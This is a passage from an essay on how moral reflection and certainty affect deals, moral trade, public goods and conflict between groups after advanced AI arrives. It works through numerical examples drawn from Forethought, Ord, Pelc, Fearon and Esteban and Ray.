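The surpluses at 50, 90 and 99 percent match those in Forethought's appendix, and the 80 percent row applies the same formula. Some deal is possible until one side is certain to win, but the terms become more lopsided as that side's chance of winning rises. The stronger side stops accepting an even split once its chance passes about 92 percent. A modest shift in power reduces the surplus only a little, since most of it remains at 80 percent and is lost only as one side gets close to certain victory.

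Two powers at 90 percent should expect a smaller surplus if they wait, even though the odds might move back towards even. A rational forecaster can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction, because if she did she would change it now. Suppose the next piece of evidence will move the odds from 90 percent to either 81 or 99, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 8,256 at 81 percent or 879 at 99 percent. The average is about 4,568, which is less than the 6,016 available today.

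The same thing happens at any starting odds, because the surplus is concave in p. The value of a side's gamble grows by a factor of about 2.5 with every ten points added to its chance of winning, so a step towards certain victory adds more to that value than an equal step back takes away. The surplus is what remains after subtracting two curves of this kind from 10,000. Its own curve therefore bends downwards everywhere, and the average of two points on it is always lower than the curve between them. In symbols, the second derivative is

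S″(p) = −(ln 10,000)² × (10,000^p + 10,000^(1−p)),

which is negative for every p.

The stronger side may want to wait anyway. Suppose the two sides would divide the surplus equally whether they made a deal now or later. At 90 percent, the stronger side would get about 6,989 units today. If it waited for the evidence, it would get either 5,866 or 9,560, a gamble worth about 7,488 to it with logarithmic utility. The weaker side would get 3,011 today, but waiting would give it either 4,134 or 440, which is worth only about 1,349 to it. It could therefore offer the stronger side 8,000 units now and keep 2,000, and both would do better than by waiting. Forethought also concludes, in general terms, that the weaker side can offer the stronger side enough to make signing early worthwhile.

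These results depend on the assumptions about utility and shared odds. If both governments valued every unit equally, each would value an even gamble at about 5,000 units, so an even split would give them nothing extra. If instead each were 95 percent sure of winning, each would demand about 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no deal would be possible. The deal also works only if neither side breaks it when it could take everything. A comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, says that powerful parties have often broken such promises.

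The example doesn't involve moral doubt, but reflection could still affect the deal. It might lead both governments to a linear view, on which twice the resources always yields twice the value, and they would then have no reason to insure. Reflection would also take time, and if they put off all major agreements until they had finished, they might learn who was ahead before making a deal and so lose most of the surplus, even if their ethical views stayed the same.

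### When the total is uncertain

In the second kind of deal, the parties may know their shares but not how much there will be to divide. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who will each have 100 units if resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they don't, with equal probability. Annie doesn't mind risk, so she values her prospects at the average, 55. Bob has logarithmic utility, so he values the same prospects at only about 32. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units in the good case and Annie will pay Bob 8 in the bad one. Annie then has either 130 or 2 units, which she values at 66, and Bob has either 70 or 18, which he values at about 35.

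Farmers make similar deals when they sell wheat in advance to a speculator. The paper also describes a deal people could have made about radio spectrum, which nobody in America could own in the early twentieth century. When someone first seriously proposed auctioning it, people treated the idea as a joke, but the first auction raised more than $600 million. Before that auction, a start-up hoping to enter the mobile phone market could have bet an established company that the auctions would go ahead. The start-up would have had to pay if they didn't, but if they did, it would have received the money just when it needed to buy a licence.

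Moral values can also motivate this kind of deal. In another of the paper's examples, Clara cares more than David about having resources in worlds where a given sum would relieve more wild animal suffering. David can agree to pay her if they turn out to live in such a world, and she can agree to pay him if they don't. The deal depends on her uncertainty about ordinary facts. Even if moral reflection made her certain that wild animal suffering was the worst thing in the world, she would still want the deal.

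### A deal about moral realism

Only deals about the normative stakes can depend on moral uncertainty itself. Suppose Ava would be strongly motivated to do good if there were moral facts, and much less so otherwise, while Ben's motivation doesn't depend on the question. Neither knows whether there are moral facts. They agree that Ben will pay Ava if an impartial judge finds that there are, and that Ava will pay Ben if the judge finds that there aren't. If the judge can't decide, nobody pays.

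The money goes to whoever has more use for it, who isn't always the person whose side wins. Forethought also imagines two mathematicians whose work depends on opposite answers to an unsolved problem. The one whose work survives pays the other, as an insurer would.

The paper's numerical example of a normative deal concerns a question in population ethics, but the same numbers would also work for realism. Ava and Ben both give the view a probability of 10 percent, and each will have 50 units of resources whether or not it is true. Ava values each unit at 100 if the view is true and at 1 if it is false. Ben values each unit at 1 in both cases. Without a deal, Ava's expected value is 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 545, and Ben's is 50. Suppose Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the view is true, in return for 6 of hers if it is false. Ava's expected value rises to 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 44 = 1,039.6,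 and Ben's rises to 0.9 × 56 = 50.4.

Ava and Ben both gain because they have different stakes in the answer, even though they agree on how likely each answer is. If Ben cared about realism exactly as Ava does, he wouldn't sell at any price she would want to pay. Different credences could also lead to a deal, but it would be a bet in which each expected to profit from what they saw as the other's mistake.

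Ava and Ben can gain much less if they become certain of the same answer. If only the two of them trade, at fair odds, the most Ava can gain is about 495 when they both give realism a probability of 10 percent, 2,475 at 50 percent, and only about 50 at 1 percent or 99 percent. She could do better in a large market by buying from many people who cared less than she did about the answer. At 10 percent, she could multiply her expected impact by about nine instead of roughly doubling it. But by the paper's formula, even a large market would barely help her if everyone were almost certain that realism was true, because the outcome she would be selling, that realism is false, would be very unlikely.

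More confident views have a different effect. Suppose reflection raises Ava's credence in realism to 0.99 and lowers Ben's to 0.01. Ben now thinks he will almost certainly never have to act on his promise, so he will ask for very little in return, while Ava thinks he almost certainly will have to. The deal looks better to both of them, just as the race looked good to all the horse owners. So becoming more confident doesn't in itself prevent this deal. Both parties knowing the answer would prevent it, but the worry is about people who go on disagreeing.

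However, the parties would probably find it easier to agree on a judge while both still thought the question was open than after their views had sharpened. Forethought suggests a wise friend whom both parties trust, or an AI model from a developer they both roughly trust. They would agree beforehand on the date, the wording of the question, and tests of the model's fairness and rigour. The model would review the state of the debate, reason about the question, and rule for one side or declare the deal void. Forethought expects an AI judge to have no personal ties to the parties, and perhaps to have biases that are easier to check than a person's. But the parties would still have to choose the model. If Ben has become certain that there are no moral facts, he may see any model that takes realism seriously as defective, and Ava may think the same of any model that doesn't.

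Bystanders have a reason to welcome deals like this, because they move resources towards people who will act on the true moral view, whatever it is, if the judge gets the answer right. But a mistaken judge would send resources to the wrong people, and could do so on a large scale if the judge were confident and everyone trusted it.

### Learning before a climate treaty

Economists have used models of climate treaties to study how the timing of knowledge affects cooperation. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) describes two opposing views. Young argued in 1994 that countries agree more easily before they know exactly who will win and lose, because their positions haven't yet hardened. Cooper had suggested in 1989 that countries agree only after they have resolved most of the uncertainty.

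An early model in Na and Shin's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (1998) supports Young. Three countries know the total benefit of cutting emissions but not how much each will receive. If they negotiate before finding out, they all expect the same benefit, and all three join the treaty. If they negotiate afterwards, at most two join. Similar countries form coalitions more easily, and the three are more alike before they learn how the benefits will be divided. Na and Shin conclude that better science could make the world worse off in this situation.

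This looks similar to Hirshleifer's effect but has a different cause. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extend the model to any number of countries and point out that its governments are neutral about risk, so they have no need for the insurance that knowledge would destroy. Knowledge does harm in two other ways. First, a country that learns it will benefit little from lower emissions prefers to stay outside the treaty and let others make the cuts. With four or more countries, only the two that benefit most form a coalition, compared with three if nobody learns anything. Second, knowledge makes the cuts more expensive. Countries outside the treaty cut according to their own benefits, so some make large, costly cuts while others make small, cheap ones, yet the total cut is no larger on average than if they had all cut the same amount.

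These results change when the countries are uncertain about something they have in common. If every country will receive the same benefit but none knows how large it is, Finus and Pintassilgo find that learning helps, because the coalition has three members either way and countries can match their cuts to the true benefit. Kolstad and Ulph also assume that all countries face the same unknown damage, but find that learning usually lowers total welfare. In their model, each country either cuts its emissions completely or not at all. When damage is low, a treaty needs more members before cutting is worthwhile for them, so learning tends to produce large coalitions when climate change is mild and small ones when it is severe. Average membership can therefore be highest when countries learn everything first, even though the world is worse off.

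Payments between countries also make a large difference. Finus and Pintassilgo find that in a world of ten or more countries, learning before the negotiations gives better results than not learning at all if the countries with most to gain can pay the others to join. Differences between countries then become an advantage, because a coalition of unlike countries saves more by dividing the cuts efficiently. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, use a more detailed model of world regions that allows payments, and also reach a much more favourable view of learning than the simple models suggest. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extends Na and Shin's model in another way and finds that negotiating before or after learning makes little difference.

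The governments in these models know what they value, so we can't learn from the models what happens when people become less morally uncertain. But the models suggest that the effect of reflection on bargaining would depend on what people learned. If everyone discovered that the future was worth far more than they had thought, each group might have more reason to cooperate. If they discovered that a proposed settlement was excellent for one group's values and nearly worthless for another's, the second group might reject it unless the first could offer something else it wanted.

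## Do sharper moral differences leave more or less to trade?

The best reply to the worry about reflection starts from the fact that groups are more likely to have something to offer each other when they want different things. Two children gain from swapping packed lunches only if each prefers the other's lunch. If reflection leaves Victoria caring about almost nothing except animals, and Paul about almost nothing except the poor, each can do things that require little sacrifice and that the other values enormously. People with sharpened views might then have more to trade than people with doubts.

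The reply is right that confident opponents can often gain from a deal. But they may need a contract to get what morally uncertain people would have given each other without one. How much they can gain also depends on what they have become certain of.

### Trading with an opponent

Ord plots every option open to two people on a graph. An option's height shows how choiceworthy it is on the first person's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how choiceworthy it is on the second person's. The points lie roughly along a line that rises to the right if the two views mostly agree and falls if they mostly conflict. One point is the default, which is what will happen if they make no deal. Both people could accept any option above and to the right of the default, because it is better on both views. Some of these options are also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is better on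 one view and at least as good on the other. A neutral onlooker would hope that the two people chose one of these.

Even people who completely disagree about an issue can have options that they both prefer to their original plans. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity fighting a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give the same amount to a charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out and suggests that they both give to Oxfam instead. They both think Oxfam is a good charity, so they agree.

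Suppose Rebecca thinks that $1,000 does 10 points of good at the gun rights charity, 10 points of harm at the gun control charity and 4 points of good at Oxfam. Christopher agrees about Oxfam and thinks the reverse about the other two. The default then scores 0 for both of them, and the Oxfam deal scores 8 for both. If only Rebecca switches to Oxfam, she gets −6 and Christopher gets 14. They can trade despite their opposing views on guns because they both think Oxfam does good.

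Ord shows that the deal doesn't depend on the gifts being equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each and he would still have $9,000 for gun control. The deal can also work despite some overconfidence. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, going without the deal looks worth 5 points to each (10 from their own gift, minus 5 from the other's), which is still less than the 8 points from the deal. In general, two people this overconfident should take the deal if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as at their own campaign.

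Stronger convictions can break that condition. Suppose reflection persuades both that guns matter twice as much as they had thought, while Oxfam is still worth 4. If they think the gifts cancel exactly, nothing changes, because the default is still worth 0 and the deal 8. But if each overrates their own side, the default now looks worth 10 points to both, and they will both refuse a deal they would have accepted before.

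Tomasik lists this kind of overconfidence among possible reasons that opposed campaigns so rarely cancel their donations. He also suggests that a less effective side may refuse any ratio other than one to one because accepting it would mean admitting that it is less effective, and that some donors mainly want to show which side they are on. The gifts may also not offset each other, since Planned Parenthood, for example, provides a lot of services in addition to lobbying.

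Attempts at political trades have had mixed results. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match Democratic and Republican donations against each other and send the money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord presumes that unresolved legal questions stopped it, while Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, writes that the Federal Election Commission eventually approved the platform and that it lacked funds. Vote-swapping sites got further, letting thousands of people look for partners in 2000 and 2004. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. But those voters were near-allies, since both preferred either man to George W. Bush.

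Sometimes no existing option benefits both parties, and they have to create one. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own project. They would achieve more by working together, but each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than carrying on alone. Suppose working alone is worth 5 to each of them, and working together is worth 12 to the person whose project they choose and 4 to the other. Neither will agree to join the other's project, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 8 for each. The person whose project they choose could also compensate the other by moving some donations to the other's favourite charity.

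### What certainty does to a favour

Rebecca and Christopher have no doubts in Ord's story. To see what happens as doubts disappear, suppose that two foundations, A and B, are each unsure between two moral views, H and L. A has credence q in H, and B has the same credence in L. Each can do a favour for the view it finds less likely. A's favour adds 50 points of value on L but subtracts 20 on H. B's favour adds 50 on H but subtracts 20 on L.

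If A maximises expected choiceworthiness, it values doing its own favour at

50(1 − q) − 20q = 50 − 70q.

When q is 0.6, this comes to +8, so A does the favour without asking for anything in return. B reasons the same way. When q is 0.95, it comes to −16.5, and neither foundation will do its favour without getting something in return. The sign changes at a credence of 5/7, or about 71 percent.

If both foundations do their favours, the result is 30 points better on both view H and view L, with a gain of 50 and a loss of 20 on each. Each foundation therefore gains 30 points however it divides its credence between the two views. The table shows each foundation's expected gain in every case.

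| Who does the favour | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 30 |
| Only the other foundation | 22 | 46.5 |
| Only this foundation | 8 | −16.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

At 0.95, the foundations face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by withholding its favour whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both withhold than if neither does. At 0.6 there is no dilemma, because each foundation wants to do its favour anyway.

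In one sense, then, certainty creates opportunities for trade. At 0.6 the foundations have nothing to negotiate about, while at 0.95 they can make a deal that gains each of them 30 points. But the deal only brings them back to what they would have had at 0.6 without one. If they can't make or enforce it, becoming more certain leaves each of them 30 points worse off.

The deal does have one advantage over hedging. Like the deal between Victoria and Paul, it needs no common unit for the two views. On view H, the gain from B's favour only has to exceed the loss from A's favour, and on view L, the gain from A's favour has to exceed the loss from B's.

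Pelc finds a similar pattern for strength of feeling. In his model, a Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to conserving public parks. Each values a dollar for their own party at γ, a dollar for the other party at −γ, and a dollar for parks at α. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel and each gets 0. If both give to parks, each gets 200α, which doesn't depend on γ. But either could then get another 100(γ − α) by secretly giving to their party instead. Committed partisans therefore have as much to gain from the deal as moderate ones, and more to gain from cheating.

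Pelc also expects people to find the deal more attractive when their opponent is more committed. His equations don't support this, because a Democrat's loss from a Republican donation depends only on how much the Democrat cares.

Ord argues that a moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Each party has to believe that the other is keeping the deal (factual trust) and wouldn't have done the same thing without it (counterfactual trust). Certainty probably makes counterfactual trust easier. If Paul has a credence of 0.4 that animals matter, Victoria may be donating in exchange for a change in diet that he was about to make anyway. If he is sure that they don't matter, she can be fairly confident that her donations are changing what he eats. But he then has less reason to keep his promise when she isn't looking.

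People can often solve this problem. Ord points out that if the parties can check on each other and call off the deal, they are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where keeping one's word can be the better choice. Suppose A and B can exchange favours every year, and each will stop for good if the other cheats. At a credence of 0.95, keeping the deal is the better choice if there is always at least a 35 percent chance of another round. Complete certainty raises this threshold only to 40 percent. The parties could also each put money into escrow and forfeit it if they broke the deal. At 0.95, the deposit has to be worth more than 16.5 points to the foundation if cheating always comes to light, and more than 33 if it comes to light half the time.

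These solutions work well for diets and annual donations, but are much less useful for a single irreversible decision about the long-term future, because there is no next round and the winner may control the escrow account afterwards.

It also matters what people become certain of. Ord notes that someone who rigidly opposes lying and breaking promises is an unusually good trading partner. Most forms of consequentialism, by contrast, imply that it is wrong to carry out one's side of an unenforceable deal if one's reputation won't suffer. Two groups of confident promise-keepers might therefore need fewer safeguards when they trade than two groups of doubtful consequentialists.

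Trading can also reward people for holding extreme views, or for pretending to. Ord worries that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Pelc similarly points out that partisans can ask for better terms if they exaggerate how strongly they feel.

### What determines the size of the gains

The example with the two foundations assumes that each favour helps one view more than it harms the other. If reflection also convinced A that its favour would harm view H by 60 points rather than 20, the exchange would leave H worse off by 10, and a confident A would refuse. Trade therefore depends on whether people with sharpened views can still help each other without much harm to their own values.

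In Tomasik's example of the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists, each side expects 50 points from a fight and gets 60 from a compromise. The extra 10 points come from choosing the concessions well. The ecologists may care more about the diversity of species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites, so the welfarists can get rid of 60 percent of suffering wild animals and still keep some of every kind. Some ecologists might even accept lifelike robots, or simulations of wildlife that leave out the suffering. On a graph of the two sides' values, the possible compromises form a curve that bulges out beyond the straight line representing the possible odds in a fight. Tomasik expects this shape whenever two sets of values aren't complete opposites.

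Reflection could make the bulge larger or smaller. If the ecologists came to care only about tigers and whales, they could give up nearly all the insects without losing anything they valued. If they instead came to value every termite as much as every tiger, they would have no minor concessions left to offer. They would be equally certain in both cases, and equally opposed to the welfarists' philosophy.

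The gains also depend on how quickly each side's satisfaction grows with its share of the resources. Suppose two equally strong sides each value controlling all the resources at 100, and could instead split them in half. Half is worth about 71 if value grows with the square root of resources, 50 if it grows in proportion, and 25 if it grows with the square. An even chance of winning everything is worth 50 in all three cases, ignoring whatever the fight would destroy. Tomasik illustrates increasing returns with an agent who believes the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This agent would rather gamble on getting all the matter in reach than accept half of it for certain. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

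Linear views, where value grows in proportion to resources, are the more worrying case because many more people might hold them. Their holders gain nothing from a simple split, so they need another basis for trade. They might, for example, want different things from the same territory. Tomasik imagines one faction that needs planets containing iron and another that needs stars for energy, which could swap. Forethought's 2025 essay adds that groups may prefer different locations, or differ in how soon they want their resources and how much risk they will accept.

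Two linear views can also be resource-compatible, as with the people who value bliss and the people who value wisdom. Suppose each group controls one galaxy, and a society with both bliss and wisdom, which Forethought calls a "hybrid good", is 90 percent as good on each view as that view's own ideal. If they build it in both galaxies, each group gets the equivalent of 1.8 galaxies instead of 1. If the hybrid is less than 50 percent as good, each group does better by building its own ideal in its own galaxy.

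Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two parties of this kind can at most double what they have, even with a perfect hybrid. A hundred groups could in principle multiply it by a hundred, but only if a single arrangement were nearly ideal on all hundred views. According to the 2025 essay, a hybrid is unlikely to come close to ideal on even two views if each values one very specific use of resources far above all others.

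People with similar views may have the least to offer each other. The same essay describes two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods, and a third who mostly cares about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods in a single act, so the two believers have little to trade. Either could probably do better by trading with the environmentalist, perhaps by building a temple in a protected forest. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences". Two hedonists could have the same problem if they both wanted to fill every galaxy with the best possible experience but disagreed about which experience that was.

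This complicates the idea that reflection is dangerous because it drives people apart. If two groups gave up rival religions and came to care about entirely different things, they would be further apart but might find it easier to trade. Trade might become harder if both groups instead became hedonists of incompatible kinds, even though they would have moved closer together.

Political polarisation seems to be the harmful kind of sharpening. Pelc argues that it pushes people apart on each issue and also ties the issues together, until a person's party predicts her views on vaccines and the climate. He calls this "dimensional collapse". A vegetarian and an advocate of open-source software can easily trade if neither cares much about the other's cause: the vegetarian gives up proprietary software for a year, and the advocate gives up meat. If diet and software both became partisan issues, each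 would feel the other was asking for a betrayal. Rebecca and Christopher would be in the same position if one of them came to see Oxfam as the other side's charity.

At the other extreme, Pelc imagines a population in which each person cares about a different issue and is indifferent to all the others. He argues that, with no obstacles to trade, these people could do as well by their own standards as a population that agreed about everything. This is plausible for conduct, because one person can give up both meat and proprietary software. It is much less plausible for money or galaxies, because what goes to one cause can't also go to another.

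Even where trade works perfectly, Pelc doesn't think anyone should welcome moral disagreement for its own sake. Someone who likes blueberries is lucky if her neighbours prefer raspberries, because she can swap with them. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong would rather her neighbours thought so too, and a deal with them is second best. (He makes an exception for beliefs that only concern one's own conduct. A Jewish and a Christian colleague who cover each other's holy days are both better off for having different ones.) The reply therefore shows at most that sharper views needn't ruin bargaining, and it gives people no reason to want their opponents' views to sharpen.

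### Whether reflection would make views linear

When a moral view has diminishing returns to resources, compromise can require very little sacrifice. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The deal would work even if both groups were completely certain of their views, because only the utilitarians keep wanting more galaxies.

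Forethought gives two reasons to think that such convenient differences may become rarer. One is that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead many more people to linear views that also give the distant future full weight. (A later section discusses whether reflection sharpens views at all.) The other is that people who become millions of times richer will soon have all the food and comfort they can use, and will spend the rest on whatever they still want more of. This needn't be anything moral. Someone might want twice as many copies of himself or shrines to his image. If the majority in the example also came to want every galaxy, it would have little reason to leave any to the utilitarians, apart from their power to resist.

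Both reasons are speculative, and present behaviour gives them only limited support. According to Forethought's 2026 paper, people today tend to give away a fairly fixed fraction of what they have, and rarely change it when they learn that a charity is extremely effective. Someone satisfied with a fixed division of her spending isn't behaving as if her values were linear, though nobody has yet been rich enough to run out of other things to buy.

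If Forethought is right, a general shift to linear views is the most serious problem for the reply, because it would remove much of the gains from trade, which better contracts couldn't restore. Certainty alone leaves those gains in place but makes them harder to secure.

### Weak concerns that many people share

People with linear views could still gain a great deal from cooperating if they also shared some weaker concern. The 2026 paper is mainly about this possibility. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, and value regardless of who pays for it.

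Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, or with something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations. If they all choose simulations, each person gets one galaxy of her own simulations, worth 1,000 points to her. If they all choose the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies worth 1 point each, or 1,000,000 points, which is a thousand times better.

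However, someone who keeps her own galaxy while everyone else contributes gets 1,000,999 points instead of 1,000,000. The extra 999 is tiny compared with what she gains from the scheme, but she gets it whatever the others do, and all million people have the same incentive. The two foundations faced the same problem, but here far more is at stake and there are far too many parties to monitor each other.

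Governments usually solve this problem by taxing people, and Forethought thinks taxation is still the best approach. In another of its examples, ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values her private projects five billion times as much as the shared good. They spend nothing on the shared good unless they coordinate, in which case they spend $99 trillion on it.

Voluntary agreements to fund a shared good are hard to design, even with excellent technology. People could sign a contract to pay only if everyone else does, but then a single refusal would stop it from taking effect. If the contract needs only 90 percent of them, each person can hope to be among the 10 percent who don't pay. Forethought also describes how people might avoid paying if they could alter their own values. Someone might deliberately stop caring about the shared good, so that the organisers had nothing to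 offer her and left her out. The others would then pay for what she used to want. If everyone did the same, nobody would pay.

Forethought also considers a form of cooperation that needs no enforcement. If the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason alike, then a person who funds the shared good gets evidence that the others are funding it too. If she keeps her resources for herself, the others probably will as well, so she can't expect to free-ride. This only helps people who accept such evidence as a reason to act, and decision theorists disagree about whether it is one.

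The gains also depend on what people want. If they always spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, coordination doesn't make them spend more. People may prefer to cooperate with a narrower group. Someone who values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as benefits to the world would rather join a billion fellow nationalists than ten billion people of all kinds. Some coalitions would fund things that outsiders find pointless or terrible, such as excessive punishments for wrongdoers.

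Most importantly, moral trade requires values that partly overlap. People wouldn't need to trade if reflection led them all to the same values, and they would have no shared good to fund if it left them with nothing in common. Even a very weak common concern can suffice if enough people have it and they can coordinate.

Moral doubt could be one source of such a concern. Suppose each of the million galaxy owners is almost certain of her own peculiar moral view, but gives a credence of one in a thousand to another view that is the same for all of them. Suppose also that she maximises expected choiceworthiness, and that a galaxy put to its best use is worth the same on either view. Her preferences are then about the same as those of the people in Forethought's example, and the scheme is worth roughly a thousand times as much to her as going it alone. If reflection lowers everyone's credence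 in the shared view to one in ten million, a million people are too few to make the scheme worthwhile, and each does better by keeping her galaxy for herself.

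## Why would confident opponents fight instead of settling?

Even people who are certain their opponents are wrong usually have a reason not to fight them, because fighting is wasteful. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states bargaining over $100. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

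More generally, suppose the first side would win a war with probability p, and fighting would leave the two sides worse off by c₁ and c₂, whoever wins, measured as fractions of what they could win. Unless they enjoy gambling, both prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂ to war. This "bargaining range" has width c₁ + c₂. A stronger side can expect a larger share without fighting.

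Fearon sets aside two explanations of war that probably matter a lot in practice. Leaders can be irrational, and they can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens. He considers three reasons rational states might fight: they may hide or lie about their strength and willingness to fight, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. He finds the last the least convincing. Moral certainty could make all three problems worse, mainly by raising the stakes.

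### What certainty does to the stakes

Suppose two groups, A and B, are contesting a territory. Like the two foundations in the previous section, they divide their credence between views H and L, with A giving q to H and B giving q to L. If A wins, the result is worth 100 on view H and 0 on view L. If B wins, these values are reversed. They could instead settle on a hybrid worth 60 on both views.

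A values winning at 100q and losing at 100(1 − q), so the gap between them is 100(2q − 1). The gap is only 20 points at a credence of 0.6, because A thinks B's victory might well be the better result, but it grows to 90 points at a credence of 0.95.

A standard way to estimate how much they would spend on the fight is a Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the gap is V, and A spends x while B spends y, then fighting gives A

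V × x/(x + y) − x

on top of what it would get by losing. A should keep spending until another point of effort adds only one point of expected value, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. The two sides are alike, so they spend the same amount, and that amount is V/4. Each side therefore spends 5 points at a credence of 0.6 and 22.5 at 0.95. The spending achieves nothing, since each still has an even chance of winning.

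An evenly matched fight is worth 45 points to each side at a credence of 0.6 (an average of 50, minus the 5 that each side uses up), and 27.5 at 0.95. The hybrid is worth 60 in both cases. Becoming more certain increases the gain from settling, from 15 points to 32.5.

The result is different if one side is stronger. Ignoring the spending, a side with a credence of 0.6 never prefers a fight to the hybrid, because even certain victory is worth only 60 to it. If a side has a credence of 0.95 and wins with probability p, a fight is worth 5 + 90p to it, which is more than the hybrid is worth if p is above 61 percent.

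| Credence in own view | Gap between winning and losing | Spending by each side if evenly matched | Gain to each from settling if evenly matched | Chance of winning above which a side prefers a fight to the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 5 | 15 | Never |
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 15 | 25 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 90 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 35 | 60% |

Most of the fall in the last column happens before anyone is very certain. A group with a credence of 0.8 is already nearly as tempted to fight as a group of fanatics.

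The last column makes fighting look more tempting than it is, because the stronger side would also have to spend resources on the fight. If it is stronger because its spending is more effective, both sides spend p(1 − p)V, and the stronger side is left with p²V on top of what it would get by losing. At a credence of 0.95, it then prefers a fight to the hybrid only if its chance of winning is above 78 percent.

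A side that prefers a fight to the hybrid may still prefer another deal to a fight. Suppose A has a credence of 0.95 and an 80 percent chance of winning. Ignoring the spending again, a fight is worth 77 points to A and 23 to B. If they use half the territory for the hybrid and let A do what it likes with the other half, A gets 77.5 and B gets 32.5, so both do better than by fighting. Fearon's puzzle therefore remains. Certainty makes the stronger side demand better terms, but it attacks only if something else prevents a deal.

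How higher stakes affect the bargaining range depends on whether the costs of fighting rise with them. Fearon measures costs relative to what each side could gain, so states with little to gain from beating each other have a wide bargaining range even if a war would do little damage. Suppose a war costs each side 8 points, whatever anyone believes about ethics. That is 40 percent of a 20-point gap but only about 9 percent of a 90-point gap. If the sides can only divide the territory, the larger gap shrinks the bargaining range from 80 percent of the territory to about 18 percent. The range doesn't shrink in the Tullock contest, because spending rises in proportion to the gap. A real war would probably involve both kinds of costs.

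### Two camps or many

*Conflict and Distribution* (Esteban and Ray, 1999) develops a general theory of conflict based on contests like this one. Each group spends resources to make its favourite outcome more likely, and total spending measures the amount of conflict. The paper proves that conflict rises if the "utility distance" between any two groups increases and nothing else changes. This distance is how much worse a group finds the other's favourite outcome than its own. For A and B, it is the gap of 100(2q − 1), so it grows as their views sharpen.

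*Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (Esteban and Ray, 2011) shows that the distance between groups matters only when the prize is public. A prize is public if the winner chooses something that everyone has to live with, such as a state religion or a ban on a language. How much the losers care who won then depends on how far they are from the winner. If the prize is private, meaning that the winners can divide it among themselves, like loot or oil revenue, the losers don't care who beat them.

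Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, give a simple version of the result. In a large population, the resources people spend on conflict, per head and as a fraction of the prize's total value, are approximately

α[λP + (1 − λ)F].

Here α is the weight people give to their group's interests in addition to their own, and λ is the public share of the prize. F, for fractionalisation, is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. P measures polarisation. It is the sum, over each pair of groups i and j, of nᵢ²nⱼ times the distance between them, where nᵢ and nⱼ are the groups' shares of the population.

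This gives two reasons why sharpened views might be less dangerous than they seem. First, if people divided up distant galaxies and didn't mind what their rivals did with their share, the prize would be private, and the distance between their moral views wouldn't affect how hard they fought. But someone who thinks suffering is terrible wherever it happens would mind very much. Second, the number of camps matters. If all groups are the same size and all distances are 1, P is 0.25 for two groups and 0.09 for ten. Reflection that spread people among many views might therefore cause less conflict over a public prize than reflection that left them in two hostile blocs.

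Data on civil wars give the theory some support. Esteban and colleagues report that polarisation has more influence on conflict when the prize is public, and fractionalisation has more when it is private. Mayoral and Ray also predict that groups in conflict will tend to be larger when the prize is public than when it is private, and a global dataset of ethnic groups largely confirms this. But neither study measures how certain anyone is about ethics. They support the theory's general structure, and we have to infer that moral certainty acts like the other sources of distance.

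Distance may also make wars rarer. The 2011 paper assumes that conflict is already under way, so it explains how severe conflict is but not how often it starts. Esteban and Ray (2008), in *Polarization, Fractionalization and Conflict*, argue that severity and frequency can move in opposite directions. Groups in a highly polarised society would lose so much in open conflict that they will accept a wide range of arrangements to avoid it, so conflict should be rare but very severe when it happens. A and B fit this pattern when they are evenly matched, since certainty makes them lose more by fighting and gain more by settling. But if a single war could decide the long-term future, even a rare war would remain a serious concern.

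A group's demands can also be more moderate than its convictions. *Polarization and conflict among groups with heterogeneous members* (Cardona, De Freitas and Rubí-Barceló, 2022) treats the policy that challengers fight for as a strategic choice, which affects how hard both the challengers and the defenders of the status quo fight. A group that became certain of an extreme view might still campaign for a milder policy to avoid provoking its opponents.

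### Hiding one's strength and resolve

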